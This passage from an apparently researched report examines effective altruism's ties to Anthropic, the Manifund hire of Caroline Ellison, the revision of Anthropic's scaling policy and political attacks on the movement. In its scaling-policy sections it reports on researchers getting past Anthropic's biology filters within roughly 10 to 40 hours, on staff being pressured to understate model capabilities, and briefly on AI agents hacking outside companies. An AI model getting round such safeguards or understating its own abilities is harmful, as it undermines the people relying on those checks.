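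Evidence about what the well-paid jobs achieve would settle the matter, but neither side provided much. A reader named emily.fan wrote that she had seen no concrete evidence for the claims of 10 to 1,000 times more impact. Rowe gave no examples of highly paid work that had achieved little, perhaps because doing so would have embarrassed people he knows.

Denkenberger objected that few members have Rowe's problem. Probably thousands of well-qualified people have looked for a job in the movement and failed to find one. Denkenberger estimated that each job attracts roughly 30 to 300 applicants, and people become frustrated after 10 to 30 unsuccessful applications. If every applicant has an equal chance, someone who applies for 30 jobs with 100 applicants each has about a 26% chance of getting at least one offer. The chance is 64% with 30 applicants per job and under 10% with 300.

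These failures are consistent with Rowe's account. Grantmakers and charities can have plenty of money but too few people they trust to spend it, in which case they will compete for a few well-known insiders and turn down strangers. This would also explain why newcomers try so hard to meet those insiders. If so, Rowe was describing temptations that established members face and the average applicant does not.

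A reader, Kestrel, reminded him that many pledgers have chosen for years to live on less than they could, and that they were unlikely to change. The essay scored 414 in readers' votes, and Mjreard's comment scored 37. Essays usually get far more votes than comments, so the gap doesn't show who was winning the argument, but the essay's score does suggest that many members shared Rowe's unease. Eric Neyman, who has at times encouraged people to make political donations, wrote that he was scared too.

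### How Anthropic's money differs from FTX's

| | FTX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The business | Executives took customers' money | A lawful company with publicly traded shares |
| The donors | Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues | Seven founders, about half the staff and a company fund |
| Timing | All of the Future Fund's grants within nine months | Most shares locked until 2027, with no deadline for giving after that |
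| Who chooses the recipients | A small staff and the regrantors they picked | Each donor, with or without advice |

Anthropic's money, unlike FTX's, was made legally, so its grantees should not face the repayments that FTX's did. The two sources of money overlap a little, because FTX invested in Anthropic. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold those shares cheaply in 2024, and the buyers could gain $35 billion from them, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

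Some critics think legality is the wrong test. Greg Colbourn, who no longer considers himself an effective altruist, told Rowe that Anthropic is far worse than FTX because the AI it builds endangers everyone. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) also treats the coming money as a reason to worry, and lists Bankman-Fried first among the harms it says the movement has caused. Colbourn's argument depends on how dangerous Anthropic's work is, and comparing the company with FTX can't settle that. But his argument does point to a conflict of interest. Many AI safety organisations exist to assess companies like Anthropic, whereas charities funded by Bankman-Fried rarely had any reason to study cryptocurrency exchanges. If AI safety staff soften a report to please a donor, they are failing at their main job.

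Having many donors makes it safer for researchers to offend any one of them. A researcher who offends one Anthropic engineer can ask another for money, or apply to a grantmaker with other sources of funding. This protection is limited, because Anthropic's donors all hold shares in the same company and a report that damages it could make all of them poorer. The seven founders have also promised almost half of the total.

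In 2022 people who wanted FTX's money could apply to a known office. Now there are hundreds or thousands of possible donors, many of whom go to the same parties and conferences as the people who want their money, so any friendship might lead to a grant. This may be why Rowe complained so much about strangers and their motives, although he said he saw nothing like the corruption of the FTX years.

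The slower timetable is the best reason for optimism. Members were discussing the dangers six months before the listing, whereas in 2022 the Future Fund made its first grants within weeks of launching. But a long wait also gives people more time to court donors, and they can adjust their careers and opinions to money before it arrives.

### Proposals for conduct when money is plentiful

Michael Townsend, who began at Giving What We Can and now works on AI, agreed with Rowe about the corrupting influence of power but said he had little idea what grappling with it would involve. He worried that people would avoid it by moving to less morally ambiguous work, and do less good as a result.

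Marcus Abramovitch replied that AI safety organisations spend money on higher salaries, perks and fancier events whenever they want something done faster, and that they should also try creativity and harder work. He said they should not spend money just because they have it, or measure success by how much they move, since moving money is much easier than moving it well. He also wanted them to make more of their reasoning public, because he thought too much of it stays in private documents and chat channels. He suggested that individuals regularly explain their decisions to a smart friend who knew them before they had influence and has no incentive to agree with them.

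Publishing more would probably do the most good, because outsiders can check an argument without judging anyone's motives. Working long hours is a poorer substitute for frugality. Long hours are a sacrifice, but ambitious people at AI labs also work them for the pay, so they are weak evidence of altruism. They are also hardest for people with children.

Townsend asked what to do about a grant that might have a very large impact but involves high salaries and details that have to stay private. Abramovitch said that such a grant had better be very good, but admitted he had no formula. He thought extravagance can be worthwhile despite its drawbacks, as long as people are aware of them.

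Rowe tentatively proposed keeping different kinds of power separate, so that money does not automatically bring social standing in the community, or the reverse. A conference organiser following this rule would not reward a donor with a speaking slot. Rowe thought the rule would be hard to establish from the bottom up, and large donors have little reason to impose it from the top. Laing's suggestion, to listen to people who have money at stake but give their opinions somewhat less weight, is easier to adopt because anyone can do it alone.

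Other members have focused on ordinary administration. They want charities to spend some of the new money on legal compliance, conflict-of-interest policies and checking prospective staff for past misconduct. They also recommend asking how a decision would look in the New York Times. That question would have been useful before spending $10 million on a House primary, but it only tests appearances, and FTX had excellent press until shortly before it failed.

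### The dispute over Caroline Ellison

In September 2026 the community had to decide how to treat Caroline Ellison, a figure from the FTX years who had left prison in January. On 11 September Chen and Carol (2026) revealed in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that she had been working at Manifund under the name "Carol" since July, first on trial and then full-time from August.

Manifund has two full-time staff and holds other people's money. It matches donors with projects and charges a 5% fee. *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) cites figures from the organisation's website showing that it has funded nearly 500 projects with almost $20 million, or about $40,000 each. Its regranting programme copies the Future Fund's.

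Chen gave personal and professional reasons. He had enjoyed Ellison's blog and invited her to a festival, where she asked about a job. He believes in redemption, and she had admitted her guilt, helped the creditors and served her sentence. She had also built a tool that found errors in Manifund's records, some worth five or six figures. He apologised for the pseudonym, which he called a "minor deception". Ellison wrote that she was deeply sorry and understood why people might not want to work with her.

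Chen also wrote that he felt "a keen debt" to the Future Fund. It had provided the seed funding for his earlier company, the prediction market Manifold, and paid for the retreat that drew him into effective altruism and the conference where he met his wife. Almost four years after the fund closed, this gratitude still affected whom he hired. He had previously argued on a podcast that Bankman-Fried himself should be "freed and put back to work", according to *Austin Chen on Winning and SBF*. This is a clear example of a donation changing how the recipient saw the donor, though Chen's temperament may also partly explain his generosity towards wrongdoers.

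Many members were angry. Cate Hall wrote in a comment on the announcement that Chen had shown "truly terrible judgment" and would probably damage other EA organisations too. Another reader noticed that most of Chen's reasons were personal, and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else. That is a reasonable question, since so many qualified people are looking for work in the movement.

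Robinson, responding as chief executive of CEA, said FTX had taught him that the community had extended trust "too easily and too fast", and he feared that Manifund was repeating the mistake. He said Ellison had not done the work to earn trust back, and that Chen and Ellison had made a unilateral decision at the expense of everyone else's reputation. According to Toon (2026), in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*, CEA would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events, for the foreseeable future.

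Chen accepted this as "entirely reasonable". He added that Manifund had moved about $10 million in a year when the whole movement moved at least $1 billion, and that he had never expected the hire to represent all of EA. Outsiders do not make that distinction. By November Ellison was a character in the Netflix series *The Altruists*, played by Julia Garner (Derschowitz, *Where Is Caroline Ellison Now?*, 2026). Jacob Davis's Jacobin article *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) also mentioned the uproar, and accused the movement of building "a playground and safety net" for a privileged few. Chen hired a friend of the movement whom he had met at a festival, which fits that description fairly well, although it is only one hire.

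Ellison's arrival also drew attention to the money that Manifund had not returned. In 2024 the FTX estate sued Manifold for $508,000, and in July 2025 it added Manifund to the case and raised the claim to at least $1,508,000. Chen says that the original $500,000 was a grant for a programme in which successful traders on Manifold chose charities to support. Most of it has gone to those charities, including about $61,000 to GiveWell, and he has offered to return the rest. Manifund can freely spend only about $400,000. Chen was considering a large donation from his own savings to help settle the case, but feared that people would avoid Manifund even if it repaid everything.

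CEA's response shows that the community can now punish a breach of trust quickly and in public, which it did not do with Bankman-Fried. But Manifund was easy to punish. CEA doesn't depend on it for money, and Chen himself called it a minor player. Robinson would risk much more by criticising one of Anthropic's founders in the same way.

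## How people move between the movement and AI labs

In early 2025, while he was running CEA, Robinson was one of three trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to choose some of the company's directors. Friendships, marriages, investments and jobs also connect effective altruists with the AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and some of these ties are older than the labs.

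### Friends, founders and early staff

Dario Amodei was a doctoral student in physics when he took an interest in GiveWell in 2008, thirteen years before he and six colleagues founded Anthropic. In 2010 he wrote a post for GiveWell's blog about where to give $10,000. He first leaned towards a group that prevented tuberculosis in adults over one that vaccinated African children, because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's. He later changed his mind. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) takes the story from a New York Times investigation and calls this way of valuing lives "alienating". But GiveWell donors normally reason this way, so Amodei held EA ideas long before he co-founded an AI company.

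Dario Amodei became friends with Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder. By 2016 the two men and Amodei's sister Daniela shared a house in San Francisco, according to Huxiu's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a Chinese article hostile to Anthropic. Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, married Karnofsky in 2017, and their wedding website said they were both "excited about effective altruism". The Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the label. Other early members of the company used it openly. Ben Mann, another co-founder, published a post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", according to Transformer. Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark have taken the 10% Pledge, as has Amanda Askell, an early employee who was once married to Will MacAskill.

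All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. Several former employees told Nolan, for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of her sources also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many came from effective altruism.

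The company now has about 5,300 employees. The Financial Times counted about 60 pledgers among its current and former staff. If all of them still worked there, they would make up about 1.1% of the workforce.

The 1.1% figure could overstate or understate EA's presence at Anthropic. Some of the 60 pledgers have left, so the share of current staff could be lower. But many people who accept EA ideas have never taken the pledge, and the figure gives a co-founder the same weight as a new salesperson. Rapid hiring also lowers the share. If 50 of the pledgers had been among the first 500 employees, they would have made up a tenth of the company while it was setting its rules. Even 1.1% is very high for a pledge that few people have heard of. If all 11,460 members of Giving What We Can lived in the United States or Britain, about one resident in 36,000 would have taken the pledge, so the rate at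 Anthropic could be around 400 times higher.

### Investors and trustees

Three of the movement's largest donors put money into Anthropic in its first years. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long funded research on the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first big funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, according to Huxiu. Dustin Moskovitz also invested early. FTX bought a stake for about $500 million in April 2022, according to the website Hustle Memo, seven months before the exchange collapsed.

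These investments probably mattered most at the start, when a new company that warned of human extinction needed backers who did not find the idea absurd. By the time Anthropic listed, its largest outside investors reportedly included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and several venture capital firms. Taking their money gives Anthropic's managers reasons to grow the company that have nothing to do with effective altruism.

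Anthropic designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to limit this commercial pressure. Its trustees hold no shares in the company, and Anthropic planned for them eventually to choose most of the board. The other two trustees in early 2025 were Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had supported for years. Bahl had worked in global health since before effective altruism had a name, so her link is weaker than Robinson's or Shah's. Still, all three had worked in or near the movement's charities and had a say over who governed an AI lab. Outsiders cannot easily tell how they used that influence, because the trustees deliberate in private.

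Effective altruists had already tried to influence an AI lab through a seat on OpenAI's board. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined its board. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and was about to become Karnofsky's brother-in-law. Open Philanthropy disclosed these connections when it announced the grant. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife had co-founded a competitor.

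In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the six directors had ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. Many people in the industry blamed the movement, but the dismissal needed four votes, and the other two came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs Quora. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Two board seats did not give people linked to EA enough power to prevail against the staff and investors.

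### Careers

Karnofsky has held more of these positions than almost anyone. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, on the idea of a "responsible scaling policy", under which a lab commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic adopted such a policy that year. He began advising the company on the policy about a year later and joined full-time in January 2025 (Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

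The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time in 2019 and eventually led the team that investigated the beliefs behind its spending on AI. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. He explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

Less prominent people often reach the labs through training programmes and career advice. MATS, one of the best known programmes, pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. 80,000 Hours has advertised Anthropic's vacancies on its job board. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026.

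In a reply to Karnofsky's post, a member of METR's staff listed 30 people at Anthropic who had already spent years on technical AI safety. Of these, 21 had worked on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had come from universities or nonprofits. The writer expected to be wrong about two of them and thought there were probably another 30 or so who were harder to classify. Anthropic has gained from the movement's training, but it has also hired safety researchers who had worked for its competitors.

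### Influence in both directions

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is the best example of the movement's ideas changing how a lab operates. Karnofsky says it is the reason the company's models became as hard as they did to "jailbreak" (trick into ignoring their safeguards) on certain dangerous subjects. To stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons, engineers had to build filters into the company's products, salespeople had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partners who sold access to Claude had to run the same filters. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, only some teams would have made this a priority and the protection would have been weak. He admits he isn't sure the result was worth the effort.

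He helped to invent the policy, so he is not a neutral judge of its success. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone was much less impressed. He thought a determined person could get past the safeguards on almost any model with about ten hours of work, which would hardly delay a serious attempt to build a weapon. A researcher who had found a way around Anthropic's biology filters replied that it took more like 40 hours, and that the company then fixed the flaw. Even 40 hours is little for a group prepared to spend months on a weapon, but the filters do stop casual users, and it is hard to see why a company concerned only with sales would have built them.

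The labs affect the movement mainly by hiring its people. Habryka guessed that almost half of the people with a talent for AI safety now work at Anthropic. Carlsmith also acknowledged that the company may be absorbing too much of the field's talent. He worried that this could produce groupthink, discourage people from criticising Anthropic, and leave the field badly exposed if the company went wrong. He joined anyway because he thought he could do more good working on Claude's character there than elsewhere.

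He also described how the job would limit what he could say in public. He needs Anthropic's approval to write about his work there. He can write freely about anything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, though he keeps the company informally updated about his plans for writing on AI. He expected informal pressure, confidential information and a lack of time to limit him further. No lab employed him before 2025, but readers of his analysis of AI risk now have to allow for his employer even when he is free to write what he likes.

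Hiring can also change the movement's strategy. Habryka argued that from about 2023 roughly 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding, excluding work at the labs, went into a two-part plan. Nonprofits such as METR would measure dangerous abilities, and labs or governments would commit in advance to slowing down once a model had those abilities. He thought people should have lobbied for immediate limits on AI development instead. Others said he had exaggerated. Karnofsky replied that the work on measurement was older than the commitments and useful without them, and that demands to slow AI down had achieved even less. Anthropic was the plan's main test, and a decision at that one company could undo years of work by people elsewhere.

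### Selection or corruption

Nick Laing, a health worker in Uganda, believes that labs change the people who join them. In a reply to Rowe's essay, he wrote that members of the movement seem bewildered when someone leaves safety work for "capabilities", the work of making AI more powerful. He said they trust people not to be "adversely influenced" by gaining power and shares.

Ben West answered that he knew of few such cases. He said Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, seemed to have wanted a profit from the beginning. The founders of Mechanize, a start-up trying to automate jobs, had unusual moral and factual beliefs that led them to the opposite conclusion from most effective altruists. Marcus Abramovitch suggested as an example the Anthropic employees who work on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Some of them had been through programmes like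 MATS. West knew a handful of these people and thought they had always been inclined to find such work acceptable. He had recently talked to someone whose main lesson from a safety fellowship was that they did not share the other fellows' fear of human extinction.

A user posting as calebp objected to this reply, arguing that intelligent people in the movement who became corrupt would still be thoughtful and have reasons that were hard to dismiss quickly. They would look much like sincere people, so West was asking for evidence that would rarely appear even if corruption were common. The user was not accusing anyone who had joined a lab.

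Good reasons for a researcher's work can be weak evidence that money hasn't biased their judgment. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that money has biased a certain researcher, and that biased researchers can give good reasons for their work 90% of the time, compared with 95% for everyone else. After hearing good reasons from this researcher, the observer should lower the estimate only to about 29%. The table shows other kinds of evidence that would be more useful.

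| What an observer might find | If labs attract people who already agreed | If labs change people |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates of safety programmes doing capabilities work | Yes | Yes |
| Thoughtful reasons for doing it | Yes | Yes |
| What the person wrote before joining | Similar to their present views | More worried than they are now |
| Change compared with similar people outside | About the same | Larger, and in the company's favour |

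West accepted much of calebp's point but thought it singled out corruption without good evidence. The most common reason he had heard from people who regretted doing capabilities work was that they knew they disagreed with their leaders but thought leaving would be even worse. If Anthropic asked him for advice, he would tell it to give such people something useful to do once they realised a colleague was corrupt.

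Neither side had the before-and-after evidence, so the thread could not settle the question. West's examples make selection plausible, and it probably plays some part, since people choose their employers. But the reason he heard most often, that leaving would be worse, doesn't clearly count against corruption. It is sometimes true, but it is also what a person with valuable shares would find easiest to believe.

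Selection can also harm the movement. If donors pay for a safety fellowship and some of its graduates go on to make models more powerful, the donors have helped speed up AI even if nobody changed their mind. Selection also makes agreement inside a lab less informative. People who think Anthropic should not exist rarely apply to work there, so outsiders can learn little from a consensus among its staff that it does more good than harm.

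Before Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he wrote that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He said that in a wiser world nobody would allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence with present knowledge. He still thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, and he intended to stay financially able to leave. He declined to promise that his views would never move towards his colleagues'. If he calls the danger small in five years' time, readers can compare that with his earlier statement, but they won't know whether he learned something at Anthropic or adapted to it.

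### The scaling policy and Karnofsky's conflict of interest

Anthropic's original policy set thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company would need before its models crossed them. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if the safeguards were not ready. The third version of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Fortune (2026), the company blamed competition and a lack of regulation. Karnofsky, who joined full-time in January 2025, began pushing for the change the following month. He led the work and defended the change at length online.

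Karnofsky argued first that Anthropic could not have kept the old commitment. As its models improved, the company would have had to protect their "weights", the numbers that make up a trained model, from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that the models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in time without stopping development, perhaps for years. He cited a report in which the research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security currently impossible.

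Karnofsky also thought that a company stopping alone would achieve little, because less careful companies would treat the pause as an opportunity and the public might not see the danger. Anthropic had turned on its stronger protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky called this a "grey zone" and thought a company that paused there would seem to be raising a false alarm.

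He also thought the policy discouraged honest assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company to stop, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, lists this among the company's justifications. The new version has separate recommendations for the whole industry, regular public reports on risk, and a "roadmap" of safety goals that Anthropic thinks it can reach. Managers who miss these goals face embarrassment and poor performance reviews, but the company does not have to stop.

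Habryka's main complaint was about trust, as he said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds. Karnofsky pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, although he conceded that it had given the impression of a firmer commitment. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had once insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear, said he had been describing what the policy contained, not promising that it would never change. Habryka was unconvinced, since a commitment means little if a company can drop it when it becomes inconvenient.

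Laing raised the conflict of interest. He found Karnofsky's defence weaker than his usual arguments, and noted that Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, "owns the company". She owned only about 1.8% of it in February, by Forbes's estimate, a stake worth roughly $7 billion. At the IPO price her shares were worth about $20 billion, of which she would keep $4 billion if she gave away the 80% that the founders have promised. The promise reduces the couple's personal interest in the share price, but they still have a reason to want it to be high, because it would give them more to donate to causes they care about.

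The conflict of interest created by Karnofsky's marriage is a reason to ask which of his claims outsiders can check, but it has no bearing on whether those claims are true. Outsiders can read the RAND report. They can see that METR's 2023 proposal, which he helped develop, already let a company carry on if its competitors did not slow down, and that Habryka, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, had said for years that the company could not protect its models from states and would have to rewrite the commitment.

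Other claims depend on Karnofsky's word. He wrote that he did not think the staff had made unreasonable judgments about their models, despite the pressure. He has a private document on when Anthropic should pause alone, which readers could not examine. He expected the roadmap to motivate people about as well as the threat of a halt had. Laing's rule is sensible here, and readers should give Karnofsky's opinion less weight than the same opinion from someone with nothing to gain.

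They should give more weight to what he said against the company's interest. He wrote that voluntary policies cannot keep the risk low, that society cannot leave the matter to companies, and that Anthropic's old rules had pressured its staff to play down what their models could do. Someone who cared only about the share price would have had little reason to publish any of this.

But the conflict of interest cannot show whether he would have reached the same conclusion without it. He had favoured escape clauses before he worked for Anthropic, which looks like evidence that he brought the view with him rather than acquiring it there. Yet he had been married to one of its founders since before the company existed, so he has never judged its policies without a family interest. Most of his colleagues hold shares too, so only an outsider could have given a disinterested opinion.

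### Outside reviewers from the same circle

Karnofsky explained that suitable outside reviewers are hard to find. Anthropic wanted reviewers with no shares in the company and no other connection that might bias them or appear to. But many of its employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviews. He also doubted that government agencies would want to comment publicly on one company's practices. The new policy in February 2026 required outside review only for models with extreme capabilities, although Anthropic had already begun an outside review voluntarily.

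The nonprofits have different rules about taking money from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large labs. As of March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from lab employees.

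Rules about donations don't address friendships and shared beliefs. In the replies to Karnofsky's post, a reader named 14 of METR's staff who had been part of the AI safety scene for years. METR's founder had worked on safety at OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra had spent years at Open Philanthropy, another colleague had been its chief of staff, and a third had spent seven years at Longview Philanthropy. A member of METR's staff objected that few of the 14 had held full-time technical jobs in AI safety before METR hired them. This was a fair answer to the reader's complaint that METR had drained the field of talent, but it doesn't show that METR is independent, because a former grantmaker can have as many friends at Anthropic as a former engineer.

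Donors can also favour some critics over others without anyone giving an order. Transformer predicted that Anthropic's staff would give a lot of money to groups that test models or propose moderate rules, and little to groups that want to halt AI development. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore wants the funding, so she has an interest in the dispute, and a grantmaker's staff could reject PauseAI simply because they think a pause is a bad idea. As with the researchers who join labs, either motive would lead to the same decision.

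Many of Anthropic's opponents come from the circle itself, which is the strongest evidence that it can still criticise its own members. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit the company in September over safety, joined more than 100 protesters outside its offices on the day it went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Both had left their labs before they spoke out. An evaluator such as METR can refuse a lab's money, but it still needs the lab's permission to test a model before release, so it has more to lose from a public quarrel than they did.

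## Who still uses the name, and who attacks it

Many of the people who link the movement to the AI labs do not call themselves effective altruists. Some have dropped the name and others never used it, for reasons ranging from embarrassment to disagreement. They gained another reason in September 2026, when Trump administration officials began using "effective altruism" as an insult.

### What Anthropic's leaders said

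In 2025 Daniela Amodei told a Wired reporter that she was "not the expert" on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, who helps write the document describing how Claude should behave, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites both remarks as examples of the company distancing itself from the movement, and adds that Dario Amodei has also told interviewers he is not a member.

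Some members were astonished by the remarks. One of them wrote a post on the EA Forum listing the family ties, pledges and trusteeships that connect Anthropic with the movement. The writer didn't mind Amodei refusing the label, but called it dishonest to suggest that the ties were weak. The writer said that evasion about facts anyone could check made it harder to trust Anthropic when more was at stake, and that Amodei could have said that EA principles motivate many people at the company.

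Anthropic has a better case than the post allows. A company with thousands of employees is not an EA organisation, and most of its staff never joined the movement, so its president can't claim the philosophy on their behalf. Askell's answer was probably accurate, since she acknowledged that effective altruists worked there and denied only that their ideas were central to the company. She also displays her own pledge on her personal website, so she probably isn't trying to hide her past. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist wrote that the company is much closer to EA than almost any other large firm, but much further from it than an EA charity. The employee found the two quotes misleading on their own, but pointed out that journalists search for the most damaging thing a person has said.

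Amodei's answer is harder to defend. She can choose her own labels, but she is married to Holden Karnofsky and must know far more about the movement than most of its members. Some people on the Forum thought it unkind to quote the couple's wedding website against her, and others replied that anyone who runs a leading AI company should expect it. "Outdated" was wrong if she meant the movement had ended, since thousands of people still go to its conferences. It was more accurate if she meant people around her had stopped using the name, but answers like hers are part of the reason they stopped.

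### Why people say "EA-adjacent"

People who share EA's ideas or its social circles but decline the name often call themselves "EA-adjacent". Members have offered at least four explanations for this, and each fits some people.

One reason people avoid the name is the damage FTX did to the movement's reputation. A member argued on the Forum that people who had happily called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 became "adjacent" afterwards, while keeping the same jobs, beliefs and friends. The writer thought they had overreacted. The movement lost more than half of its expected money in a few days, and people who had built their lives around it assumed that outsiders blamed them as much as they blamed themselves, although most outsiders had barely heard of EA. But the reluctance is older than the scandal. A British member recalled that many people working in EA areas already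 avoided the name before 2020, partly because the community liked to describe EA as a question rather than an identity.

Some members would avoid the name for professional reasons even if there had been no scandal. As one reader observed, people discount a forecast that the New York Yankees will win the World Series if it comes from a Yankees fan. A policy adviser who warns about AI as a declared effective altruist has the same problem. More members now work near political and commercial power than in 2018, so more of them have to consider how the label will look to colleagues. Some also want to protect their privacy. A member who recruits for leadership jobs in the movement said that quite a few candidates had declined the jobs because they didn't want people criticising their personal lives on the Forum.

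Other people disagree with what they think the name stands for. Anthropic's staff have decided that it is right to build advanced AI under some conditions, while many effective altruists think it is wrong. A PauseAI activist has the opposite objection and believes that the AI industry has corrupted much of the community. The activist uses the name less, but still defends the principles when asked. Both would mislead a stranger by saying "I'm an effective altruist" without explaining further. A member of the community compared this to a liberal Episcopalian telling someone who has only met Mormons that she is a Christian.

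Dislike of the culture can keep away even people who accept the ideas. One newcomer, who became interested well after FTX collapsed, said at their first meetup that they would never use the label in public. They expected listeners to picture someone who reads a lot of blog posts and works in tech or finance, not someone who compares charities carefully. A long-standing member stopped using the label after complaining to CEA's community health team about a popular writer and getting what seemed a weak response. Another reader said the complaint was based on factual mistakes.

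How people answer different audiences helps to separate these motives. Someone worried about their reputation will admit the connection to friends and play it down to journalists, while someone disappointed in the community may do the reverse. The member who complained to CEA, for example, said they were more likely to acknowledge their ties when an outsider was mocking EA. Amodei's answer to Wired looks like concern for reputation when compared with what she and Karnofsky wrote for their wedding, though she may have changed her mind in the eight years between.

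People may not know their own motives. One member listed several possible reasons for calling themselves EA-adjacent, including job prospects, wanting to persuade the listener and a belief that "typical" effective altruists were more committed than they were. They admitted that they might be telling themselves a flattering story, and that EA's low status could be the main reason.

In the 2024 EA Survey, a questionnaire for people in the community, 53% of respondents chose an answer above the midpoint of a five-point scale when asked how comfortable they felt telling others about their involvement. On a seven-point scale, 70% did so when asked if they would feel comfortable bringing a friend to EA spaces. Both questions were exploratory. The difference in scales accounts for only a few points of the gap, since two of the five options (40%) lie above the midpoint on the first scale and three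 of the seven (43%) on the second. Respondents seem to have worried more about what outsiders would think of the name than about what a friend would think of the people.

Many EA-adjacent people would not fill in a survey for effective altruists, so these figures represent them poorly. The figures probably overstate how comfortable people with EA ideas were with the name, even in 2024, two years before the political attack.

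### The campaign of September 2026

Conservative writers had criticised effective altruism before the administration did. Erwin's earlier op-ed, *'Effective Altruists' Want China To Win The AI Race*, compared its followers to hippies who had wanted America to destroy its nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In July 2026 Pirate Wires (2026), a news site about technology and politics, republished an essay arguing that the movement's equal concern for everyone would eventually dissolve America. Its author noted that many effective altruists had renounced the name after FTX but the ideas had endured.

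The administration joined in after several heads of AI companies called for slower development in mid-September, following a series of incidents in which AI agents hacked outside companies. An account belonging to the Pentagon's research and engineering office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, who runs that office, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump, said EA organisations belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

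*Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as casting effective altruists as the enemy. The remarks Scribner quotes from Trump himself were about AI, not EA. "The robots will not be taking over," he told Nvidia's chief executive, calling the idea a hoax.

Then a memo began to circulate in the White House. Its author, an outside political adviser to Trump, wrote that effective altruism put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and hypothetical future people over the living. According to Curi and Caputo, the memo lists abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" among the movement's supposed causes, mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, and has a passage called "The Anthropic knot" on the company's family and professional ties. The adviser named both Amodeis as people who had built the network, although they had said for years that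 they were not effective altruists.

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, published a report on the same ties and offered to brief policymakers and regulators. Its staff wrote that Anthropic's founders had pledged $40 billion to "manipulate American public opinion". The figure is close to the March estimate of the founders' charitable pledge, but the founders have not named recipients, so nobody can know that the money will go to influencing opinion.

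The administration's stated concern was that slowing AI development would let China overtake the United States. Forlini adds a worry about the stock market, which has risen with the shares of AI companies, and writes that the attack on EA became a way to discredit public anxiety about AI "before it hardens into legislation". Curi and Caputo's sources said Trump's surrogates saw Dario Amodei as an easy target during the midterm elections because of his politics and his warnings about AI. His company had also fallen out with the administration earlier in the year.

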